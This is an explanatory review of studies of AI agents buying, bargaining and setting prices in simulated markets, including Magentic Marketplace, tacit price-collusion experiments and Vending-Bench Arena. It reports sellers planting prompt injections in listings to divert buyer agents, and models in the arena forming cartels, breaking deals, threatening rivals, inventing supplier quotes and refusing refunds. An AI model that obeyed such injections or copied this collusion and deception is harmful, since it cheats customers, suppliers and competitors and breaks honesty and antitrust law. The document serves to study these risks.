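Microsoft researchers built a larger market and tried models from several developers in it. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, simulated 100 customers and 300 businesses, in one version Mexican restaurants and in another building contractors. A customer might want a plate of crispy flautas somewhere with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searches the listings, writes to businesses, receives offers from their agents and pays for one. The researchers score each purchase as follows:

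customer's gain = value of the order × fit − price paid

The fit is 1 if the order includes everything the customer asked for and 0 otherwise. The value is twice the average price of the items. If a meal costs $20 on average, its value is $40, and buying it for $18 is a gain of $22. If the customer asked for live music and the restaurant has none, the fit is 0 and the same purchase is a loss of $18.

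Each market seems to have run on a single model. The experiment therefore compares markets run on different developers' models, and it can't show how a customer's agent from Google would deal with a restaurant's agent from OpenAI.

All the models strongly favored the first offer they received, choosing it between 60% and 100% of the time and rarely choosing the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some conditions. The tendency was weakest for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, where it chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%. Taking the first of several equally good offers saves time and doesn't hurt the customer, but the customer loses out when a better offer would have arrived later. If most customers' agents behave like this, a restaurant gains more by answering quickly than by lowering its prices.

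Agents also made worse purchases when they had more options, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that the same habit is part of the reason. When the number of search results rose from three to a hundred, customers' total gain in the restaurant market fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 was running with minimal reasoning, so it might have done better with more reasoning. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they found. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this did not lead to better purchases.

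### Which agents fall for a dishonest seller

The Microsoft team also let some businesses cheat in their descriptions. Some of these businesses invented awards, made up glowing reviews or warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others used prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in the description for the agent reading it, such as an order to always choose this restaurant.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all of these manipulation attempts. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them too, although the strongest prompt injection had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B and Alibaba's small Qwen3-4B were much easier to manipulate, and prompt injection often diverted all their payments to the cheating business. Invented awards and reviews also worked on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B.

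OpenAI's models appear in both groups, so a customer could not have judged an agent's resistance to manipulation by its developer. The models' ranking also depends on what is measured. Sonnet 4.5 was the hardest to deceive but among the quickest to take the first offer. A marketplace that tested agents only for manipulation would have ranked it first and missed a weakness that any seller who answered quickly could exploit without lying.

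With one model on both sides, it is also hard to separate how gullible the buyers are from how manipulative the sellers' messages are. The design of *Toolflation* (2026) can separate the two. The goods are software tools, and the buyers are two coding agents, one running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and the other on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The sellers run on those two models or on models from xAI, DeepSeek and Google. They write the tool descriptions from which the buyers choose, and they can rewrite them nineteen times. Each buyer meets each kind of seller on two platforms, which makes 20 markets.

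The paper's main conclusion is that seller agents "distort tool markets" by spontaneously optimising their text for AI readers. A market may therefore have this problem even if no business sets out to cheat. However, all ten sellers in a market run the same model, so the paper doesn't test what happens when sellers running rival developers' models compete for the same buyer. Most of the markets also ran only once, which is too few runs to establish that a particular pairing of models affects the outcome.

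### Unequal agents in 2025

The 2% figure from Stanford HAI in the previous section comes from *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), in which nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba bought from and sold to each other and copies of themselves. Its results are now out of date, because the weakest model, GPT-3.5, was already old at the time and even the strongest ones are generations behind those in *Toolflation*.

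The agents haggled over fifty real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The researchers repeated each sale with five budgets for the buyer, ranging from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost. At the lowest budget, any price the buyer could afford would lose the seller money.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues measured how much a weaker agent costs its user by comparing sales between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, the baseline, with sales in which a weaker model replaced one of them. When GPT-3.5 was the buyer, the price rose by 2%, which halved the average discount from 6.1% to 3.0%. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, the average payment was 14% lower than in the baseline.

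The researchers describe this 14% as lost profit, but they calculated it from the prices paid, so it is lost revenue. Profit must have fallen by a larger percentage, because the seller's costs stayed the same. For example, if a seller buys something for $80 and sells it for $86 instead of $100, revenue falls by 14%, but profit falls from $20 to $6, or by 70%. The percentages also mostly reflect house prices, since the average payment in the baseline was about $1.4 million, so they are a poor guide to what a weak agent would cost somebody buying a phone.

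DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-3.5 come from different developers, but they also differ greatly in capability, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the two differences. In a second experiment, six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 traded with each other and with DeepSeek-R1, and larger versions got better deals in both roles. A difference in capability is therefore enough to produce unequal deals, even between models from the same developer. There may also have been a developer effect, but neither this experiment nor the PieArena rankings give any particular reason to think so.

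The seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. With GPT-3.5 as the seller, the discounts that the best and worst buyers got differed by only 2.6 percentage points. With GPT-3.5 as the buyer, the gap between sellers was 14.9 points. Bergemann and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulator where the seller names the first price. In the 2025 experiment the buyer makes the first offer, so going first can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps a weak seller can concede more than a weak buyer, since the bargaining starts near the retail price and a careless seller can drop to cost or below.

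OpenAI's o3 got the best prices in both roles but closed fewer deals than average at every budget. In the later tournament by Bergemann and colleagues, it closed more deals than any rival. The model had the same name in both studies, so the difference probably came from the rules and instructions. Results from one simulator are therefore not enough to describe a model as stubborn or flexible.

### Budgets that agents ignore or reveal

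Some agents went over budget. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, overspent at a rate of 11.8% and GPT-3.5 at 6.3%, while the other seven models stayed below 5%. Qwen2.5-7B also had the highest rate of selling below cost, 7.9%. But keeping to a limit and bargaining well are partly separate skills. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest rate of overspending, 0.4%, while o3, a far better bargainer, had a rate of 2.7%.

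Buyers with larger budgets also got smaller discounts. The average discount was nearly 9 points lower at the highest budget than at the lowest. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because a buyer who can't afford the retail price can only buy at a discount. But that doesn't explain why some buyers with high budgets paid more than the retail price. Zhu, Sun and colleagues read a sample of these conversations and found that the seller had often asked about the budget early on. The buyer's agent gave the figure, despite instructions not to reveal it unless necessary, and the seller then raised the price towards it.

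The asking prices in Project Deal seem to have had a similar influence, since sellers who named higher prices in their interviews got more for their items. Requests for tough bargaining made no detectable difference. A buyer using an agent like those of 2025 would probably have been safer stating a budget close to what the product should cost than revealing the most they could afford.

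## Rival sellers that set prices without communicating

In the markets described so far, a buyer's agent and a seller's agent talked until they agreed on a price. Sellers also compete with each other, usually without talking. Each sets its own price, sees what the others charge and adjusts. They may keep undercutting each other to win customers, or they may collude tacitly and keep prices high.

Software could collude in this way before it used language models. In a 2020 experiment by Calvano and colleagues, two programs learned by trial and error how profitable each price was, a method called Q-learning. They ended up charging more than the competitive price, but only after long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put GPT-4 agents in the same market and told them to maximise long-run profit. The agents reached high prices within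 300 rounds. They set higher prices when warned against actions that "undermine profitability" than when told that cheaper products sell more. Concern about price wars was one cause of the high prices. When the researchers reset a market and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agent set a higher price.

Lee's experiment, from October 2026, tests what happens when the sellers run different models.

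### The market and the temptation to undercut

Lee's market has four sellers, each run by a small, cheap model: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano or DeepSeek's Flash. Every product costs 1 to make. In each round, an agent sees all four prices from the last 20 rounds, its own sales and profits, and a short plan and insight it wrote the round before. Then it sets a price. The goal given in the prompt is the highest profit over the long run, and the prompt contains nothing about undercutting, cooperation or how customers respond to prices.

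The sales of seller i, as a share of all potential customers, are:

sales(i) = e^((2 − price i) / 0.25) / (sum of e^((2 − price j) / 0.25) over all four sellers + 1)

The 1 at the end stands for the option of buying nothing. Cheaper sellers get more customers, but the cheapest doesn't get everyone because the products differ a little. A seller earns a profit of its price minus 1 on each unit it sells.

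If each seller charges what is best for itself given the other prices, all four charge 1.33 and earn about 0.08 per round. This is the competitive outcome. A cartel would charge 2.05, and each member would earn 0.20. With these profits, the collusion index is:

collusion index = (average profit − 0.08) / (0.20 − 0.08)

An average profit of 0.14 therefore gives an index of 0.5.

When prices are high, each seller has an incentive to undercut the others. If all four sellers are charging 2.05 and one cuts its price to 1.50, its margin falls from 1.05 to 0.50, but its share of potential customers rises from 19% to 68%. Its profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34, while each rival's profit falls to 0.08.

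The gain of 0.14 per round lasts only until the rivals respond. If they go back to competitive pricing, the seller that undercut them earns 0.08 per round instead of 0.20. Two such rounds cost it 0.24, more than it gained from one round of undercutting. A seller that expects this response earns more by leaving its price unchanged, so prices can stay high without any agreement.

### Four copies of the same model

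Lee tested 11 combinations of models, running each market 20 times for 200 rounds and measuring the results over the last 50.

Markets with four Claude sellers had an average index of 0.79, and the sellers usually settled within 15 rounds on a single price between 1.75 and 2.25. Gemini markets averaged 0.72. Sixteen of the 20 came close to cartel profits, and the other four stayed at 3.00, the price every Gemini seller posts in the first round. DeepSeek markets averaged 0.24, but few were near that average. In half of them, sellers cut prices one cent at a time until they were close to the competitive price. In the other half, prices settled between 1.6 and 2.2.

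GPT markets averaged −0.15, below the competitive benchmark, mostly because prices were too high. The index measures profit, which falls when prices are too high as well as when they are too low, so a negative value does not necessarily mean fiercer competition. If all four sellers charge 3.00, about 93% of potential customers buy nothing, each seller earns 0.03, and the index is −0.40. The index is also −0.40 if they all charge about 1.14, which would be a bargain for buyers.

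In 14 of the 20 GPT markets, prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2. The average over all 20 was 2.62, well above what a cartel would charge. The GPT agents' notes contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay near their rivals' prices, so prices followed whichever seller had moved last.

*Faithful yet Collusive* (2026), which uses the same profit-based index for markets with two and three sellers, interprets a negative value as "destructive competition". Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, instead calculates the index from prices. By that measure, Lee's GPT markets score 1.78. These sellers therefore appear to compete fiercely when the index uses profits but to be worse than a cartel when it uses prices, so a study needs to report both.

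### Markets with more than one developer

In six of the mixed markets, two sellers ran one model and two ran another. In the seventh, each seller ran a different model. The last column gives the mixing effect, which is the difference between the mixed market and the average of the matching same-model markets.

| Market | Collusion index | Average price | Runs that settled, of 20 | Mixing effect |
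|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 | |
| Gemini only | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 | |
| DeepSeek only | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 | |
| GPT only | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 | |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 | +0.16 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 | +0.25 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 | +0.06 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 | −0.19 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 | −0.36 |
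| DeepSeek and GPT | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 | −0.15 |
| All four | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 | −0.38 |

Mixing models had no clear effect overall. The average index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in same-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Which models were paired mattered much more. All three pairs that included Gemini had a higher index than expected from their same-model markets, and all three pairs without it had a lower one.

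Most of these individual effects are uncertain. Across seven tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is about a 30% chance of at least one. After Lee corrected for this, none of the seven effects was significant on the main test. The reduction in the market with all four models is the best supported, because it narrowly passed the correction on a second test and was nearly the same in both batches of ten runs (−0.39 and −0.37). The effect for Gemini with GPT was −0.30 in one batch and +0.43 in the other, so even its direction is uncertain. The large differences between same-model markets, with Claude and Gemini well above DeepSeek and GPT, remained significant after correction.

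The record index of 0.92 for Gemini with Claude may reflect prices that offset each other rather than especially good cooperation. Gemini markets averaged 2.29, above the cartel price, and Claude markets averaged 1.91, below it. The mixed market averaged 2.08, close to the midpoint of 2.10 and almost exactly what a cartel would choose. Profits can therefore rise simply because one model charges too much and the other slightly too little.

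Buyers paid less in mixed markets, where the average price was 1.72, than in same-model markets, where it was 2.08. The price in each mixed market was below the average for its two models' same-model markets, though only barely for Gemini with Claude. Much of the difference comes from GPT, which overcharged badly when competing with copies of itself but less so against other models. In the three pairs without GPT, mixing lowered the average price only from 1.90 to 1.82. Mixing made little difference to sellers' profits, so a regulator who looked only at profits would miss the savings to buyers.

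### How the opening price sets the level

Lee attributes Gemini's influence to where prices start and when they stop falling. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50. DeepSeek's and GPT's openings varied, so the table gives their averages. It also shows how often each model lowered its price in the round after a rival newly undercut it.

| | Opening price | Cut after being undercut, rounds 2–30 | Cut after being undercut, rounds 31–200 |
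|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 3.00 | 51% | 22% |
| DeepSeek | 2.74 | 63% | 31% |
| Claude | 2.50 | 54% | 18% |
| GPT | 1.87 | 23% | 30% |

In markets with Gemini or Claude, prices started above the cartel level and then fell. After about 30 rounds, Gemini changed its price in only 8% of rounds and Claude in 3%, so prices tended to stay where they were. Gemini's prices started and ended highest, so the sellers it competed with also ended up charging more. DeepSeek sellers had an index of 0.87 in markets with Gemini, compared with 0.24 among copies of themselves.

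A high opening price does not guarantee that prices stay high, though. DeepSeek opened higher than Claude on average, but prices in DeepSeek markets ended up much lower because DeepSeek changed its price in 77% of the early rounds and usually responded to being undercut by lowering its own price. Having one Gemini seller among four did not guarantee high prices either, since half of the markets with all four models ended near the competitive level.

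Lee didn't test one Gemini seller against three copies of another model, so we don't know how many Gemini sellers it takes to raise prices. Another experiment could test the explanation directly by making Gemini open at 2.00. If the markets then settled at lower prices, the opening price would be the cause; otherwise, it would be something about how Gemini responds to its rivals.

The late rounds also fit poorly with the textbook account, in which the threat of a price war keeps prices high. Gemini and Claude responded to only about one in five new undercuts, but the other sellers may not have known how rarely they retaliated. DeepSeek's notes mentioned price wars in 53% of rounds, and Fish and colleagues showed that such notes can raise an agent's price. Prices may therefore stay high because agents avoid provoking retaliation that would rarely come.

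### One unstable model is enough

Lee counts a market as settled if at most five of the last 50 rounds contain a price change of more than half a cent. By this measure, 102 of the 120 markets without GPT settled, compared with only 11 of the 100 with GPT. Markets where every seller was Gemini settled in 19 of 20 runs, but those with one Gemini seller and two GPT sellers settled in only one of 20.

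GPT sellers kept moving slightly towards their rivals' prices, the rivals responded, and the adjustments never ended. The number of developers doesn't explain this, because among markets without GPT, 50 of the 60 mixed runs settled, compared with 52 of the 60 same-model runs.

Buyers can do better in an unsettled market than in a stable one. When GPT competed with Claude or DeepSeek, the average price was 1.55, below the 1.91 that four Claude sellers charged. But in five of those 40 runs, the average price fell below cost. Real sellers couldn't afford that for long, and if some went out of business, the survivors would have fewer rivals.

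There is little reason to attribute this instability to OpenAI's models generally rather than to GPT-5 nano with reasoning set to the minimum. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues reran their two-seller experiment using GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort. The average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a cartel price of 1.92. Average profits were about 43% of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level. The number of sellers and the prompt also differed from Lee's, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the better model or the extra reasoning. But longer reasoning clearly doesn't always lead more capable models to cut prices to the competitive level.

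### Who gets the profit

In the markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. Putting these prices into the demand formula shows what six cents are worth:

- Each Gemini seller gets 19.6% of potential customers and earns 0.85 × 0.196 = 0.167.
- Each DeepSeek seller gets 25.0% and earns 0.79 × 0.250 = 0.197.

If all four had charged 1.85, each would have earned 0.187. Each DeepSeek seller gains 0.010 per round by charging six cents less, and each Gemini seller loses 0.020. The Gemini sellers could recover about half their loss by matching the lower price, since each seller would then earn 0.178. But Gemini rarely responds to an undercut after round 30, so the gap remains.

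Economists call this pattern price leadership. One firm sets a high price, and the others charge slightly less and take more of the customers. Lee found a consistent order across the six pairs, in which DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. Gemini, which raised prices the most, therefore earned the least of the three models that kept prices high. The gap between Gemini and Claude was small, and the two tied in 14 of 20 runs. Lee reports the same order for the market with all four models, except that Claude finished slightly ahead of DeepSeek.

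This can also happen when all the sellers use the same developer's model. Fish and colleagues had already seen it between two GPT-4 sellers with different prompts. The seller whose prompt stressed profitability charged more but earned less than the seller whose prompt said that lower prices increase sales. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) had GPT-4 agents choose how much to produce instead of what to charge. The leading firms cut their output, which pushed prices 12% to 32% above the competitive level. Every firm gained, though not equally.

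Lee's figures suggest that a business need not avoid the model that leads. The next table gives the collusion index of two sellers running the model on the left when the other two run the model at the top.

| | Against Gemini | Against Claude | Against DeepSeek | Against GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Claude | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
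| GPT | 0.17 | −0.32 | −0.48 | −0.15 |

Gemini was the most profitable choice against Claude, DeepSeek and GPT. It earned less than its Claude and DeepSeek rivals, but it raised prices so much that it still earned more than any other model would have in its place. Being a follower was better only against Gemini. Two sellers switch models together in this comparison, so a seller that switches alone might not get the same benefit. Still, businesses that choose a pricing agent by its profits could choose the one that is worst for their customers.

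In the same decomposition used at the start of the report, the seller's own model accounts for about two thirds of the variation in this table, the rivals' model for about a quarter, and pair effects, including noise, for the remaining tenth. Pair effects accounted for only 1.5% of the variation in how models divide a surplus in bargaining, but with 20 runs per market, chance could explain a good part of the larger share here.

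### What the agent can see

Lee used one prompt and showed every agent all its rivals' past prices. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) shows that results can depend heavily on such choices. In one of its markets, the cheapest seller gets all the customers, which should make competition especially strong. Agents that saw the raw list of past prices and set a new price every round still kept prices high against copies of themselves. Prices ended up near the lowest possible level when agents instead saw only summaries of their own results and chose a range of prices to draw from over the next 25 rounds.

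The researchers then changed these features one at a time in a market with demand like Lee's. Letting agents choose a range of prices made little difference as long as they still saw the full price history. Hiding the rival's prices and replacing the history with summaries lowered prices the most. They ran each version only five times, and results varied widely between runs, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.

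Hiding prices from one seller may not protect customers. In a mixed market, where only one of two agents could see its rival's price, that agent kept its own price high. The other agent learned from its own sales that it could charge a lot without losing customers. The first agent sometimes cut its price briefly to win customers back. Both sellers could keep their prices above cost.

Lee's ranking of the four models could therefore change if the models received different information. The same model may behave quite differently for a pricing company that gives it a weekly summary than for one that gives it every competitor's latest price.

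### Patience, data and model size

Sellers can also differ in ways unrelated to their developer. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied several of these differences, mostly in markets with two sellers. The main experiments used a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek made by training one of Alibaba's Qwen models to imitate DeepSeek's R1. The researchers ran each combination ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds.

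They controlled patience by giving each agent a discount factor, the value today of a dollar earned in the next round. At 0.95 the dollar is worth 95 cents, and at 0 the agent should care only about the current round. In theory, a seller sticks to a high price if its discount factor is at least:

(profit from undercutting − profit from colluding) / (profit from undercutting − competitive profit)

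With Lee's numbers, this is (0.34 − 0.20) / (0.34 − 0.08), or about 0.54. The formula assumes that a single undercut makes every seller charge the competitive price forever. Under that assumption, a seller with a discount factor of 0.95 should hold its price, and one with a discount factor of 0 should undercut.

Two patient agents settled at a price of 1.80, 22% above the competitive price of 1.47, while two agents with a discount factor of 0 charged the competitive price. When a patient agent faced one with a discount factor of 0, the price was 1.62, or 10% above the competitive price. When both were patient but only one could see its rival's past prices, the price was 1.58, or 7% above. The difference in patience may have mattered only because it was extreme. When Fish and colleagues told two GPT-4 agents that earlier profit was always preferable, the average price fell only from 1.689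 to 1.685.

Keppo and colleagues repeated these tests with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, five times each. Two patient agents charged 2.31, while a patient agent paired with an impatient one charged 2.00. The researchers took this as confirmation that differences in patience weaken collusion. Buyers did pay less, but the patient pair had priced far above the cartel price for two sellers, 1.92, which maximizes their joint profit. According to the demand formula, two sellers charging 2.31 gain only about 14% of the extra profit a cartel would earn over competition, while two sellers charging 2.00 gain about 96%. By the collusion index, the difference in patience made collusion much more successful.

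Differences in model size had little effect on price. When the 32-billion-parameter model competed with a 14-billion-parameter version, they settled at 1.78, compared with 1.80 for two copies of the larger model. The mixed pair took 458 rounds to settle instead of 195, and the study had no market with two small models. This evidence supports the claim that collusion can survive differences in size, which is weaker than Keppo and colleagues' claim that such differences can strengthen collusion by making one model the leader and the other the follower.

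It's also unclear which model was the leader. In the run the researchers describe in detail, the larger model held a steady price early and often wrote about avoiding price wars. But it charged less than the smaller model, both before and after prices settled. At their final prices, the larger model (about 1.75) would earn roughly 0.34 per round and the smaller one (about 1.80) roughly 0.30. In Lee's terms, the larger model was the follower, which profits more.

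More sellers made collusion harder, although less so than the published figures suggest. With three sellers, the final price reached the full cartel level, at 2.00. It was 1.63 with four and 1.51 with five. Keppo and colleagues report these prices as 36%, 11% and 3% above the competitive price, but they always use the competitive price for two sellers, 1.47. The competitive price falls as sellers are added, to 1.37 for three, 1.33 for four and about 1.31 for five, so the final prices were 46%, 23% and 15% above it.

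Finally, Keppo and colleagues paired the language model with a Q-learning program. The two sellers' prices never settled, and the lower one ended 2% to 8% above the competitive level. The researchers therefore suggest that a variety of algorithms protects buyers, but a single run by Bichler and colleagues shows that it doesn't always keep prices low. They paired a language model with a simple program that raised its price one step after a sale and lowered it one step after a round without one. The language model started copying the program's price in round 3. Both then made sales, so the program kept raising its price, and by round 21 both had reached the highest price allowed.

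### Telling agents not to collude

Keppo and colleagues also told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid tacit collusion, without explaining how. The price that two patient agents charged fell from 2.31 to 1.04, just above their cost of 1. This is well below the competitive level and leaves each agent with about a tenth of its competitive profit, so few businesses would keep the instruction voluntarily. GPT-5-mini may be prone to extremes even without the instruction. Two agents told to care only about the current round charged 1.05, when 1.47 would have been the sensible price.

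Garra tested a milder message on two sellers running DeepSeek-V3.1, a warning in the prompt that the market was being monitored, and got a weaker result. The price-based index fell from 0.57 to 0.24, but six of the seven runs still ended above the competitive price. Deducting a penalty from the sellers' profits worked better, reducing the index to 0.08. The penalty grew with the size and duration of the overcharge, and the sellers saw only their reduced profits, not the rule behind them. In a related experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, which Lee summarises, a written ban did not reduce collusion.

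These experiments used different models and wording, so it's hard to say why one instruction worked so much better than the others. Ordinary business instructions may matter as much. Without any warning, Garra's index was 0.57 when the prompt included an instruction not to undermine profitability and −0.17 when it included a reminder that lower prices sell more. In this small experiment, that change of wording lowered prices more than the warning did.

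## Rival sellers that can email each other: Vending-Bench Arena

In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the AI testing company Andon Labs, rival sellers can email each other, whereas the sellers in Lee's markets could see each other's prices but not write to each other. One seller can propose a minimum price and the others can accept, so they don't have to collude tacitly, though any of them can later break the agreement.

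### Running a vending machine for a year

The arena grew out of Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, which tests one model at a time. The model gets $500, a vending machine in San Francisco and one simulated year to make money. It finds wholesalers on the internet, haggles with them by email, stocks the machine and pays $2 a day for the site. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try bait-and-switch tactics, trusted suppliers can go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the score is the money in the bank at the end.

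In the arena, each model runs its own vending machine at the same location as its rivals. The models can email and trade with each other, but each is still scored on its own balance. Customers almost always choose the cheapest option, so even a small price cut can take most of a rival's sales.

Agents write to each other under pseudonyms. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, they know their rivals are AIs but not which models they are. An agent therefore can't set out to favour its own developer's models, though it could still recognise one by its writing.

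### Cartels from February to June 2026

In the February games, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel with Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. According to the fan site Claude World, all three rivals agreed to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Futurism reported that Opus 4.6 also steered rivals towards expensive suppliers and sold stock at a markup to those that badly needed it.

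*Andon Labs*, a digest of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes how an early version of the model went further. It turned a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer, then threatened to cut off the supply to dictate the competitor's prices. Andon Labs never tested the final version, which may have behaved better.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then made more money than Claude Opus 4.7 in the arena, mostly without such tactics. Opus 4.7 invented competing quotes when it haggled with suppliers, and it paid none of the hundreds of refunds customers asked for. GPT-5.5 cited real prices and refunded everyone, although it took part in price cartels.

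In May, Opus 4.8 lost to both of them. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that it still fixed prices, though less often than earlier Claude models, and that it had dropped their other deceptive and power-seeking tactics. When it declined to collude, it seemed to do so for fear of punishment, which is not very reassuring. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had refused on ethical grounds. In one game, Opus 4.8 received a proposal to coordinate prices and considered whether a rival might report it for collusion, using the simulation's tool for flagging unfair behaviour. It decided that the rules allowed coordination, accepted the proposal and raised its main drink prices by about 34%.

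Claude Fable 5 competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in five games in June. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 started every cartel, Opus 4.8 accepted its invitations and GPT-5.5 never did. A model that joins cartels but doesn't start them can therefore seem harmless in games where no other model proposes one.

Fable 5 also wrote about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, which gave it more chances to collude. But even after Andon Labs accounted for the number of emails, Fable 5 wrote about coordination more than twice as often, so email volume doesn't explain the whole difference. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two were equally inclined to collude, a gap that large would appear about one time in ten.

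Fable 5, which finished last in the arena, described price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run, it considered an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization".

### Broken agreements in July

The July line-up had models from three developers: Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot. The models began coordinating prices once they learned that their machines would compete. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it.

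Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games. It also broke 11 agreements, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It identified price-fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, but later proposed price floors anyway. To judge which model is least reliable, we would need to know how many agreements each one made, since a model that makes more agreements has more of them to break.

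Opus 5 averaged $11,182 when playing alone. Some press reports, including the one in Vending Times, mistakenly gave that figure as the highest balance in the arena games. According to TechFeed, GPT-5.6 Sol finished slightly ahead of Opus 5 in the arena. The table lists solo and arena results separately and includes the September games.

| | Arena games | Average arena balance | Average single-player balance |
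|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | about $7,400 | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | about $7,000 | $11,182 |
| Kimi K3 | July | about $3,200 | |
| GPT-6 Sol | September | $10,530 | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | $8,094 | $9,235 |
| Grok 4.7 | September | $7,930 | $10,537 |

Opus 5 made about $1,600 more than GPT-5.6 Sol when each played alone, but about $400 less when they competed, so a lead in solo play evidently doesn't guarantee one in competition.

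### From a price floor to a price war

Price agreements are fragile in this market. If three sellers agree to charge at least $2.15 for a can of soda, one of them can win nearly every customer by charging $2.14. Suppose each can costs the seller $1 and the three machines together sell 30 cans a day.

1. **Proposal and acceptance.** One seller emails the others to suggest the floor, and they agree. Each sells 10 cans a day and earns 10 × $1.15 = $11.50.
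2. **Breach.** One seller drops its price to $2.14 and takes all 30 sales. It now earns 30 × $1.14 = $34.20 a day, or $22.70 more than before, and the others earn nothing.
3. **Discovery.** If the others notice after one day, the cheat has gained $22.70. If they need a week, it has gained about $159.
4. **Response.** The others cut their prices too. In the worst case, the price falls to cost and nobody earns anything, so the cheat loses the $11.50 a day that the agreement would have brought.

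Two days of price war cancel the gain from one day of cheating, but a week of cheating takes two weeks to cancel, so cheating is most profitable when the other sellers are slow to react. The temptation to cheat is also stronger than in Lee's market, where a slightly lower price won only some of the customers.

One agreement between Opus 5 and Kimi K3 followed part of this course. TechFeed reports that Opus 5 abandoned it but didn't tell Kimi K3 for a week, while both rivals charged low prices. Kimi K3 ended the July games with less than half of either rival's balance. The agreement can't account for such a large gap, but a seller that keeps to an agreement while the others undercut it will lose customers.

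In an earlier arena game, a rival called Eastport strayed from an agreed price. Opus 4.8 warned that it and another seller had far deeper reserves, and that Eastport "would bleed out first" in a price war. It then asked Eastport to restore its prices and promised to keep its own where they were. Lee's sellers could punish a rival only by cutting prices, which cost them money too. Sellers in the arena can email a threat first, which costs them nothing if it works.

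### No cartels in September, but plenty of lies

Newer Claude and GPT models behaved quite differently two months later. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes four games between these models and xAI's Grok 4.7. None of the models colluded. Opus 5.5's predecessor had taken part in cartels in every game. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time, so a lack of opportunity can't explain the change.

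All three models deceived suppliers, however. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see as it wrote, or if its reasoning shows that it made up the number on purpose. This standard is stricter than PieArena's.

Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the results were its previous distributor's prices. It also claimed to have bought from that distributor for months, when it had done so for about three weeks. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda, and its supplier refused its request to lower the price to $1.00. Opus 5.5 then told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the competitor matched the invented price.

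Grok 4.7 misbehaved in the most ways. It lied to rivals as well as suppliers, refused most refunds and wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't been charged for and sold stock it had promised to remove. It was also the first GPT model Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers.

Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 lied about their suppliers' prices in single-player runs, so this kind of dishonesty doesn't require competition with other models. A firm could therefore test for it before putting an agent into a market with rivals. Cartels are harder to test for in this way, because an agent can form one only if it meets someone to collude with.

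These rounds also give little reason to call one developer's models honest and another's dishonest, because a developer's next model sometimes behaved differently from its last. Between July and September, Anthropic's newest Opus model stopped colluding, while OpenAI's newest Sol model started lying to suppliers.

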